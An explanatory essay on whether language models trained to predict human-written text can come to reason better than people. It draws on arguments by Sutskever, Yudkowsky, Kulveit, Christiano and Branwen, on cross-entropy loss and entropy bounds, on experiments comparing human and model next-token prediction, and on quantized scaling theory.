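# Can Training on Human Text Teach a Language Model to Reason Better Than the Average Person?

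## The question and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, developers feed it an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjust it until it predicts that text well. Later stages turn it into a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, which holds conversations and works through problems. Since people wrote most of the text used in pretraining, can a model come to know more, or reason better, than the average person, or than any of the people who wrote it?

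A common first answer is no, on the grounds that a model that learns to imitate people can at best equal them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, disputed this view, which he summarized as "you can only copy people", when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in March 2023. He argued that a good enough model, if asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, may work out the answer even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever replied that it would come from data on ordinary people. He said that predicting their words well requires a grasp of the thoughts and feelings behind them, and that a model with that grasp could extend it, up to a point, to an imaginary person of far greater ability. He cited no experiment for this conjecture.

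*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, examines the intuition in more detail (GPT-N stands for some future model in OpenAI's GPT series). It starts with the reasoning that seems to lie behind the intuition. If people wrote all the text on the internet, a model could predict that text by simulating them. This would be far more than prediction requires, but it would be enough, so nothing in the training would push a model past human ability. For instance, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it does not appear in the text and isn't needed to predict it. The same goes for proofs of theorems that are too hard for any mathematician.

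The author replies that people are only part of what produces the text, because they also write down what the rest of the world does. Suppose the internet holds many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human. Stockfish chose the moves, even if a person typed them, so a model that could play at Stockfish's level would predict those pages better than a model that played like a person. In this argument, "learning chess" can mean that the model might contain something that works as a chess engine, or that someone could build a strong chess player out of the model by showing it the opening moves of a game between two Stockfish engines, playing whatever move it predicts, and repeating.

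The post allows that a real model might be unable to learn chess that well, and argues only that this doesn't follow from people having written the text. One reader accepted the possibility but objected that extracting the signal from the noise is the hard part. Chess is also unusual in having a superhuman player, Stockfish, whose every move can be written on a line of text. So the post refutes the claim that human authorship by itself sets a ceiling, but leaves open how far a model can surpass its writers in subjects such as medicine or law.

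Some prominent researchers still expect models to run out of things to learn from human data. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes David Silver and Richard Sutton as writing that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit". In a talk covered by NUS News, a Singapore university's news site, Sutton showed a video of an infant crawling about and examining toys. He said that people generate new knowledge through experience, which models that learn from human-generated text and images still cannot do. But Silver and Sutton are asking what it would take to reach superhuman intelligence, and a model could fall well short of that and still outdo most people at most things.

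### Better than whom?

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish four standards: the average person, the best person in a field, the best single writer in the training data, and all people combined. A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

The average person is easy to beat on knowledge. MMLU, a common test of language models, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including medicine, law, mathematics and computer science, and hardly any adult has studied more than a few of these. On reasoning, how hard the average person is to beat depends on the task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, describes specialised systems that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025 at the level of a human gold medallist. It also reports that leading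 systems had trouble counting the objects in an image, which most adults do easily.

Matching the best person in a field is much harder. But human experts specialise, as a reader of *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* pointed out. A system that equalled the best cardiologist at cardiology and the best tax lawyer at tax law would therefore be more capable overall than any one person, even if it surpassed no expert in their own field.

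A model can also be compared with the best single writer in its training data, who may not be the best person in the field. A model trained only on the games of chess beginners might come to beat every one of them and still lose to an ordinary club player. Similarly, the finest surgeon in a country may never have published anything, in which case the best writer on surgery in the data is someone else. The intuition that models can "only copy people" is about this comparison between the imitator and the people it imitates.

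All people combined is the highest bar, meaning everything that anyone knows or could work out using any tools people have made. The unknown genome and the unproved theorems belong here, and a model that failed on both could still be ahead of every individual alive. Stockfish is hard to place on this scale, because a model that played chess as well as Stockfish would beat the best human player but do nothing that humanity, which built Stockfish, could not already do.

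### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token for Claude is about 3.5 characters of English. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

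Training then compares these probabilities with the word that the writer actually used. The measure is the loss, or in full the cross-entropy loss, and for a single token it is

loss = −log₂(probability the model gave to the true next token).

Because the logarithm is base 2, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave the true token a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits; for a probability of 1/2 it is 1 bit, and for a probability of 1 it is zero. In the textbook's example, the loss is about 1.2 bits if the next word is "all" and about 3.6 bits if it is "that". The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens, so if four successive tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss is (1 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4, or 1.75 bits. After each batch of text, the training algorithm slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would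 have lowered this average. The model predicts each token from the writer's actual preceding words, whatever it predicted earlier. Nobody has to mark the predictions, because the text contains the correct tokens.

No amount of training brings the loss to zero, because earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next. When a writer reports the toss of a fair coin and nothing earlier in the text reveals the result, even the best possible predictor has a loss of one bit on "heads" or "tails". The entropy floor is the part of the loss that no predictor can remove.

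A model can lower its loss by learning very different kinds of things. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2", which can teach a model some arithmetic, and one naming Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own*, which teaches it a fact. Enough sentences like their example "The professor said that he" might teach it to associate professors only with men. The loss depends only on how much probability the model gives to what the writer wrote, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the writer was right.

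The text used to train language models differs from what average people would say. C4, a public collection of web text, contains 156 billion tokens, and a large part of it seems to be patents, Wikipedia and news. Dolma, a larger collection, contains three trillion tokens and includes academic papers, books and computer code. Developers filter such collections for quality, often by preferring pages that resemble Wikipedia or books. People in the United States and other developed countries write a disproportionate share of the text. Patents and academic papers are mostly written by specialists, who write carefully about their own subject. Even a model that only copied its training text would therefore often copy people who know more about the subject than the average person does.

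### From base model to deployed system

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", a good base model will probably produce "Charles" and then "Darwin", because such text usually continues that way. Without the "A:", it might continue with a second question, as if the text were a quiz. Anthropic describes pretrained models as not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions.

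Post-training is everything developers do to the model's weights afterwards. Part of it is further imitation, using the same loss as before on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses. Another part, reinforcement learning, goes beyond imitation because the model learns from its own answers, and training shifts it towards those that score well. The score may be based on which of two answers people preferred or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

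Two further terms concern how people use a model once its training is over. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. The model starts with a raw score for every candidate token, and the software divides these scores by the temperature before it converts them into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(score/temperature) / sum of exp(score/temperature) over all tokens.

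At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token even more likely. In the "So long and thanks for" example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at a temperature of 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. Near zero, the model gives its most probable token almost every time. Temperature doesn't change the weights, so it can affect how well a model does on a test without changing what the model has learned.

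A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered at once chose "a sugar cube" and made up a justification for each line. A model that first wrote out its reasoning compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models were bad at multi-step reasoning in their heads but quite good at it when allowed to think out loud.

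### Predicting text and doing the task

The loss measures how well a model predicts text, and that is a different thing from how well it performs a task that the text describes. Jurafsky and Martin treat the two as separate kinds of accuracy and measure them separately, the one on unseen text and the other with tests such as MMLU. The two can come apart. Because the loss is an average over all tokens, a model can lower it by getting better at names, punctuation and stock phrases while its algebra stays where it was. And where the text is a weak student's homework, the best prediction of the next line may be a mistake. (It is also possible for prediction to be harder than the writing was, as with the Stockfish games.)

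A model trained to predict words can still do more than match up words. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares denying this to supposing that people think about reproduction while doing sums because evolution selected their brains for reproducing. A child who hears a teacher say "three plus three is" can reliably predict the next word by learning to add. The post also describes an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model tracks its position in the line using curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare one quantity with another. This mechanism is far more than a table of which words tend to follow which, but it counts characters, so it provides little evidence about whether prediction teaches a model to reason through a hard problem.

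Test scores of the systems people use cannot settle that question either, because every such system has been through post-training. Anthropic, for example, says that Claude "is not a bare language model". Bengio and colleagues find that earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computation in pretraining, but that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The Olympiad results came from systems of this newer kind. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever added that when developers design reinforcement learning, they "take inspiration from the evals", meaning the tests on which they will report results. Test questions also leak into the training data, since MMLU is on the web, and a model that has seen the questions will score higher than its ability warrants. A high score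 may thus reflect pretraining, post-training, longer computation or leaked questions, and researchers cannot tell from the score how much each contributed. To find out what a model learns from the loss alone, they have to test base models, or train models of their own on text whose writers' ability they have measured.

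## What a perfect predictor of human text would have to do

The loss has a lowest possible value, and a model could reach it only by doing certain things well. Let P be the true distribution of text, meaning how likely each token really is to come next after a given passage, and let Q be the distribution that the model assigns. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

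H(P), the entropy of P, is the entropy floor, the loss of a predictor whose probabilities are exactly right. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss that comes from the differences between Q and P. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Written out as sums over the possible next tokens x,

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

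Adding the two cancels the log₂ P(x) terms and leaves −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x), the model's average loss on human text.

Suppose that after "Would you like a cup of", half of all writers continue with "tea", a quarter with "coffee" and a quarter with "cocoa". The lowest expected loss a model can reach is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2, or 1.5 bits. A model that assigns a probability of ¼ to "tea", ¼ to "coffee" and ½ to "cocoa" has an expected loss of 1.75 bits, which training can reduce by at most 0.25 bits.

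*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that the floor is a property of the text, not the model. Giving the predictor more of the preceding text never raises it. Nobody can calculate the floor for real text, because nobody knows P. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) estimated it from how the loss falls as models grow, treating the level where the curve flattens as the entropy and the rest of the loss as divergence.

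The formula has no term for the ability of the people who wrote the text. Anything that brings Q closer to P lowers the loss, including a skill that none of the writers had.

### Why predicting a line can be harder than writing it

The best-known argument that predicting human text is harder than writing it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that anything a person writes is human text, while a predictor has to work out which of the many things a person might have written this person did write. He imagines someone effortlessly making up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that had heard the first three words and could give "mongo" a probability of 20% would need an extraordinary understanding of the speaker. It could also play the speaker convincingly, but that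 wouldn't mean it was only as clever as the speaker. People also make mistakes without trying, while a predictor has to predict which mistake they will make.

His clearest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Suppose the page's author picks two of the 1,061 four-digit primes at random, multiplies them, and writes the product and then the primes in random order. The author needs only one multiplication to write a line such as "16,051,813; 7,919; 2,027".

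A predictor that has seen only the product and can't factor it can use the product's size to rule out fewer than a hundred of the candidates. It spreads its probability over the rest, so its loss on the first prime is about 10 bits (log₂ of 1,061 is 10.05). Some products narrow the candidates further. A product near 90 million can only come from two primes above 9,000, which leaves a little over a hundred candidates and a loss of about 7 bits. A predictor that can factor knows both primes and is unsure only which comes first, so its loss is 1 bit. Once the first prime is known, any predictor that can divide predicts the second with no loss. Being able to factor therefore lowers the loss by up to 9 bits a line, even if the person who wrote the page could not have factored any of the products.

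Cao and Vempala (2025) state in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that generating whole documents and predicting them token by token are the same problem only if computation is unlimited. A program can produce sentences of the form "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ..." with little computation by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but completing such a sentence requires factoring the number. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which studies what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, similarly finds that fitting a model to data can produce a more complex program than the one that generated the data.

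Few web pages list prime factors, but many report what happened in the world, and Yudkowsky mentions news stories and the results sections of scientific papers. Suppose a medical paper describes a drug and the design of a trial, then continues, "The death rate in the treated group was", and that the next word is "lower" in half of such papers and "unchanged" in the other half. A predictor that uses only these frequencies has a loss of 1 bit. One that uses the biology well enough to be right nine times out of ten, and gives its choice a probability of 0.9, has an average loss of 0.47 bits. The researchers who wrote the sentence didn't have to predict the result, because they read it off their data. In practice, the predictor can often copy the result too, since a paper's abstract usually gives it before the methods. Chance also decides part of any trial's outcome, and no predictor can remove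 the loss that comes from it.

Yudkowsky adds that people spend hours or days on much of the text on the internet, whereas GPT-4 has to predict each token with a fixed number of layers of computation (he suggests about 200 steps in sequence).

### Sutskever's claim about the process behind the text

Yudkowsky credits Sutskever with a short version of the idea, that learning to predict text is learning to predict the causes "of which the text is a shadow". Sutskever made a similar claim in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, in March 2023. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* quotes Sutskever as saying a network trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

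Sutskever's reason, given in the transcript of the conversation *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), concerns compression. A good predictor makes it possible to store a text in fewer bits, and the number of bits needed is the predictor's total loss on the text. Sutskever grants that a network may appear to learn only statistical correlations, but he argues that to compress them really well, it has to learn what gave rise to them. For example, the rule for adding takes up much less space than a table of a million sums, and it also works for sums that aren't in the table.

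This is a good argument about what the best compression would contain. Sutskever presented it as an account of what networks actually learn, which is a stronger claim. A network that never finds the rule can still lower its loss by using cruder patterns, just as a predictor that can't factor can still improve its guesses by using the size of the product. Distinguishing between two states of the world also wouldn't improve a model's predictions if people would write the same text in both.

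Sutskever's later remarks are more mixed. In his second interview with Patel, he described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but he also said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He said a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data that models have and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the same mistakes.

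### The optimum and what a network can reach

Yudkowsky's examples describe the predictor with the lowest possible loss. A real network has a limited number of weights and a limited amount of text to learn from. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) expresses this with a formula of the following kind, where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, and A, B, α and β are positive constants:

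loss = floor + A/N^α + B/D^β.

If the second term is by far the largest part of the excess, the network is too small and more text hardly helps. A larger network hardly helps if the third term is by far the largest, because the limit is then the amount of text.

Some text would remain unpredictable however far developers took this. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short scrambled string. Computing the string is quick, but no one knows a practical way to recover the text from a good hash except by guessing. If the text is a password of thirty random letters, the hash almost completely determines it, so the lowest possible loss on the password is close to zero. A model that cannot invert the hash has a loss of 141 bits on the password, and no computer could search through all the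 possibilities. Factoring products of large primes presents a similar problem. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't succeed at it, and Cao and Vempala show that, on the usual assumption that factoring is hard, language models fail once the numbers pass a certain size. Such text is effectively random to any predictor that could exist, so *From Entropy to Epiplexity* counts it together with random content.

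What a network can learn also depends on how it is trained, because each small change to the weights has to lower the loss a little. A network might learn to factor products of two four-digit primes this way, since learning only to test for divisibility by 1,009 would improve its predictions on about one line in 530. Designers of hash functions try to ensure that no partial method like this helps.

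Networks fall short of the optimum on ordinary prose as well. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained pairs of identical networks on the same text, one to predict the next token and the other to predict the previous one. The probability of a whole text is the same in either direction, so the entropy is too, and two perfect predictors would have the same average loss. In networks with about 405 million weights, the loss was 4.15 bits per token forwards and 4.19 backwards for English, and 4.02 and 4.13 for French. Because the entropy is the same, these gaps must be additional divergence in the backward models. The gap grew when the networks could see more context, and the forward direction was consistently easier across eight languages.

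Papadopoulos and colleagues offer factoring as one explanation, since a network that reads a multiplication backwards gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest. The experiment proves that the backward networks had not reached the optimum, but it can't show how far the forward networks were from it.

A theoretical result also favours prediction. Cao and Vempala consider a small program that reads a stretch of k tokens and checks it for some property, such as whether each step in a calculation follows from the last. Suppose it flags the model's text more often than real text, and let a be the difference between the two rates. They prove that someone could use this checker to adjust the model's probabilities and lower its loss by at least a²/4k per token (in units of about 1.44 bits). So if a network has the lowest loss possible for its size, and a slightly larger one would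 do hardly any better, the smaller network can't be making many mistakes that such a checker would catch. This holds even if nobody supplies the checker during training.

The theorem helps explain why models trained to predict single tokens produce coherent arguments, but its conditions are demanding. If a checker flags the model's text 20 percentage points more often than the training text over stretches of ten tokens, the guaranteed reduction in loss is only 0.04/40, or 0.001 units, so training would have to come very close to the minimum loss to rule out such a model. The theorem assumes that training reaches that minimum, which nobody can guarantee in practice. It covers recurrent networks, an older design than the one used in today's large models. The time the network may need also grows faster than exponentially with the length of the stretch, k, which is why the result doesn't conflict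 with the difficulty of factoring. Finally, the theorem guarantees only that the text resembles the training data, so a model trained on faulty calculations would reproduce the faults.

### Is the task "harder than being a human"?

Yudkowsky ends his post by calling it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human. He infers that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

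Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote the main reply under Yudkowsky's post. He agrees that predicting the internet has no ceiling at human intelligence, but thinks the comparison with being a human is wrong. Brains also predict what the senses will report, and that task has no ceiling either. His example is a friend who worked on the data analysis behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a job that required predicting the outcomes of vast numbers of particle collisions. Astral Codex Ten likewise describes a person as a predictor of the next "sense-datum". If neither task has a ceiling when done perfectly, neither is harder in the abstract. Kulveit argues that people and GPTs differ in the data they predict, how they are built and the limits on their resources.

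Kulveit also objects to inferring what a model will do from what would minimize its loss. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, but the impossibility of the task reveals very little about them. A predictor with limited resources would waste them by trying to predict random errors. For systematic errors, he thinks the method that uses the fewest resources is often to emulate the process that led to them, which makes the predictor more like an imitator than Yudkowsky allows.

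Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't meant to compare the two tasks in the abstract, and agreed that such a claim would be false. He meant that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He wrote the post in reply to people who think that training on human text can't produce abilities that humans lack. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complains that Yudkowsky retreated to a weaker claim than the one in the post. Another reader defends the post as an argument that a model already as good as people at everything can still lower its loss by getting better than people at some of the predictions that text calls for.

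That much holds despite Kulveit's criticism, and like the example of the Stockfish games, it shows that human authorship doesn't set a ceiling. It doesn't establish how much a model would reduce its loss by surpassing people, which depends on how often predicting ordinary text requires hard reasoning. It is also little evidence of what any particular model can do. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, illustrated this in the same discussion with a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games does no better than random play, and the difficulty of perfect play is no reason to be impressed by it.

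Some kinds of text may set a ceiling on a predictor's ability even though text as a whole does not. The commenter titotal proposed training a model on all human chess games, with computer games removed. He argued that however well the model predicted, it would be learning how humans play and would lose badly to the chess engine Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often state an outcome before the events that led to it. If each game record named the winner first, Shlomi argued, one could ask a good enough predictor for a game that White wins and get superhuman play.

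Probability theory supports titotal here. If White wins half of all human games from some position, learning that White won can at most double the probability of any move in that position. So a brilliant move that one player in 10,000 would find still has a probability of at most two in 10,000. The predictor might need to judge accurately which positions are winning to get these probabilities right, but it would still mostly predict ordinary human moves.

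Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or by making that prediction. Measuring the loss doesn't answer this, so he suggested comparing two ways of using a model to forecast how a news story will turn out. In one, the model predicts the outcome directly from what it has absorbed about such stories. In the other, it predicts the words of a person reasoning about the story step by step, and that person's conclusion becomes the forecast. If the second forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from reasoning steps it copied from people, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects, and thought copying human steps would be more useful for most economically valuable work. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a model close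 enough to the optimum would have almost no use for the copied steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before any model got that far.

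## How much of the loss depends on hard reasoning

If predicting ordinary text often took hard reasoning, a model would have to reason well to reach a low loss. One way to check whether it does is to give people the same prediction task. People reasoned better than the language models of 2020, so they should also have predicted text better if the loss depended mostly on reasoning.

### People and models at the same game

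A widely cited figure suggested that people were better than language models at predicting text. In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro put the perplexity of people at about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a perplexity of 12 is the uncertainty of choosing among 12 equally likely words. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced the human figure to a study whose participants had rated how human various sentences seemed, without predicting any text. The researchers then fitted a curve to the ratings of some weak models and extended it far beyond their data to the rating a person would get.

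Shlegeris and colleagues built a website where people guessed the single most likely next token in a random stretch of web text, saw the real one, and guessed again. Sixty people, some from the researchers' own lab and others from a Facebook group, made 18,530 guesses and earned $30 an hour. They were right 29% of the time. On the same text, GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, beat every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%, so practice seemed to help little.

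The loss depends on how much probability the predictor gave to the true token, so the share of right guesses doesn't measure it. A person can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in a second experiment 54 people compared tokens two at a time. They read a passage, saw the real next token beside one that a small model had produced, and rated how likely each was to be the real one, choosing from eleven percentages between 1% and 99%. Such comparisons can be turned into a probability. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, someone who thought the true token twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third would have to give it a probability of 1/(1 + ½ + ¼), or 57%. Shlegeris and colleagues extended this calculation to the full vocabulary by sampling the alternatives that mattered most. By this estimate people had a higher perplexity, and so a higher loss, than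 GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 117 million weights.

The second result is less reliable than the first. It is based on 1,640 comparisons over 120 passages and assumes that everyone shares the same probabilities. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and someone who knows which token is more likely but says 99% when 80% would be right is penalized heavily. The researchers accept that part of the high perplexity probably comes from people being bad at stating probabilities.

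Tokens handicapped the human players in both experiments, because a player may know the next word and still not know where the model's vocabulary splits it. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap in correct guesses shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of this came from tokenization, because leaving out the other tokens also removed many rare names, which models know and most people don't.

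The models had also practised on billions of tokens. People who call a Go program superhuman are comparing it with the best of a great many players, who have trained for years, but next-token prediction has no comparable human experts. Shlegeris and colleagues think that with enough practice some people might beat GPT-2 small or the 1.3-billion-weight GPT-Neo, but even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger models.

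GPT-2 wrote less coherently than people do, and some people could still outscore language models on MATH, a set of competition problems. So models that reasoned worse than people were already competitive with them at predicting text, and probably better. Yudkowsky argued that predicting text is a different task from writing it, and Shlegeris and colleagues add that some of what helps a model predict text doesn't affect whether the text makes sense. A model can therefore have a lower loss than people without reasoning better than they do, or even as well as the average person.

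### What the models do better

Reading research gives some idea of where the models' advantage comes from. People read predictable words faster, and psychologists measure this by tracking readers' eyes or by having them press a key to reveal each word. If a model predicts as people do, readers should slow down on the words where its loss is high. In early studies, the models that predicted text best also matched reading times best. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that this relationship reversed from about 2022. They reran the analysis with many models on two sets of reading times, one for stories and explanatory articles and one for newspaper editorials. In both, the match improved with model accuracy up to a point and then got worse, because the better models gave high probabilities to words that readers did not find predictable.

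Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory, first of all memory of the training text. A model has read far more than any person, so it can predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers never knew the answer or have forgotten it. An analysis of reading times found that models predicted proper names much better than readers did, and that the gap was wider for larger models. In another study, some training on biology and physics textbooks made a model better at matching readers who knew those subjects, but too much training made it worse.

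Remembering the passage also helps with prediction. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, can access any earlier word in their input as easily as the most recent one. When a text repeats a passage, they give the repeated words probabilities near one, while people predict those words much less well. In several studies, restricting a model's access to earlier words made its predictions match human reading times more closely.

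Oh and Linzen call this evidence "observational and preliminary", because the experiments didn't vary what readers knew or had to remember. A model that reasoned better than human readers would also predict more words than they do, and reading times alone could not show whether its advantage came from reasoning or from knowledge and memory. But the models have a clear advantage at recalling Elvis's birthplace and repeating an earlier paragraph, which take no reasoning.

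### How small the reward for reasoning could be

Even if hard reasoning lowers the loss, it may lower it very little. Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that one token in 10,000 depends on hard reasoning, and that a model able to do the reasoning saves 3 bits on each of these tokens. Its average loss falls by

3 × 1/10,000 = 0.0003 bits per token.

For comparison, Shlegeris and colleagues measured perplexities of 29.3 for GPT-Neo-125M and 17.8 for the version with 1.3 billion weights on the Pile, a varied collection of text. These are losses of about 4.9 and 4.2 bits. The difference between these two fairly weak models is more than 2,000 times the entire reduction in loss from reasoning in the example, so someone comparing the two losses wouldn't notice if the larger model had failed to learn to reason at all.

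A model can learn a skill even if that skill has little effect on the average loss. Training changes the weights in response to individual tokens, and one in 10,000 tokens in a collection of three trillion is 300 million tokens. If a single skill helped predict all of them, the model would have plenty of examples to learn from. But if they required a million different skills, each would come up only 300 times, and using the same weights to store names and dates might lower the loss more. How often each skill is useful therefore matters more than the share of the loss that depends on reasoning in general.

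### The argument that the last bits matter most

The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known case for expecting reasoning anyway, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He traces a model's loss through training, in bits per character. An untrained model starts at 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is, and that a space appears about every five characters, lowers the loss to about 5 bits. Learning vocabulary and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

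Once a model has learned the simple patterns in text, mistakes that any reader would notice hardly affect the loss. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream", where "he" should be "she". A model that guesses between the two pronouns at random loses one bit, which is only 0.014 bits per character when spread over the 73 characters of the correct sentence. If someone is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later with no explanation, the mistake adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen argues that errors like these are eventually the only ones left to correct, so further progress requires the model to handle causes, people's intentions and logic. He summarizes this as "the last bits are deepest", and compares these bits to the rare decisions in a person's life. Almost everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it,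 he notes, but one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison.

Part of Branwen's argument relies on a human benchmark. He puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 by having people guess upcoming characters. Branwen argues that a model would have to understand what people understand if it got below 0.7 and predicted every text as well as a person could. The website experiments are evidence against using human loss this way, because small models seem to have predicted web text better than the players while understanding much less. (If careful, practised people can reach 0.7, the players were a poor sample, and the models that beat them had not reached the human level.) The claim that simple patterns eventually run out does not depend on a human benchmark.

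Branwen himself worried that learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or that a model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns indefinitely. He concluded that these fears were mistaken because GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, an ability he thought GPT-2 was too small to have learned.

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist agrees that the loss will keep falling and that a perfect predictor would have a large fraction of all human abilities, but he disputes that models will get smarter fast enough to matter. He suggests that most of the abilities people care about might lie in the last small amount of loss above the entropy floor, which researchers would need much larger test sets to detect. He also doubts that GPT-3 was much smarter than its predecessors. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's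 comparison, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, though BERT-Large had extra training on each task and GPT-3 saw only examples in its input.

Nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, though he no longer endorsed everything in the draft containing this prediction when he published it. The prediction looks wrong for the systems that now solve Olympiad problems, but reinforcement learning may explain some of their ability.

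### Which skills a model learns first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, provide a way to make the disagreement more precise. They suppose that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum may be a fact, a method such as addition, or any other basic skill, and the model either has it or doesn't. If every skill saves the same number of bits whenever it applies, a model does best to learn the skills in order of how often they apply. Michaud and colleagues assume that the k-th most common skill is needed for a share

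p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

of all tokens, where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the shares add up to one. After a model has learned the first n skills, the loss that it could still remove is roughly proportional to n^−α. Each skill arrives suddenly, but there are so many of them that the total loss falls smoothly.

They tested the idea on an artificial task of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. The networks learned them roughly in order of frequency, each one quite abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. Since all the puzzles were equally hard, the experiment shows the effect of frequency alone, not how long a model takes to learn a skill that is both rare and difficult.

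For real language, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, an open series of increasing size, on each of about 10 million tokens. The average loss fell with model size at a rate that implies an α of 0.083. With this value, their formula implies that a skill needed for one token in 10,000 would be about the 475th that a model learns. A model that had learned every more common skill would still have about 57% of the removable loss left, so skills that are negligible individually could together account for more than half of it. The remaining loss would also fall slowly, because halving it would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

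This is consistent with Branwen's claim that later gains come from rarer skills, but rare skills aren't necessarily deep. A forgotten singer's birthplace comes up at least as rarely as many methods of proof, and the formula treats the two alike. It also treats skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy might be more realistic. If so, a model would learn a kind of reasoning that depends on several other skills later than its frequency alone implies.

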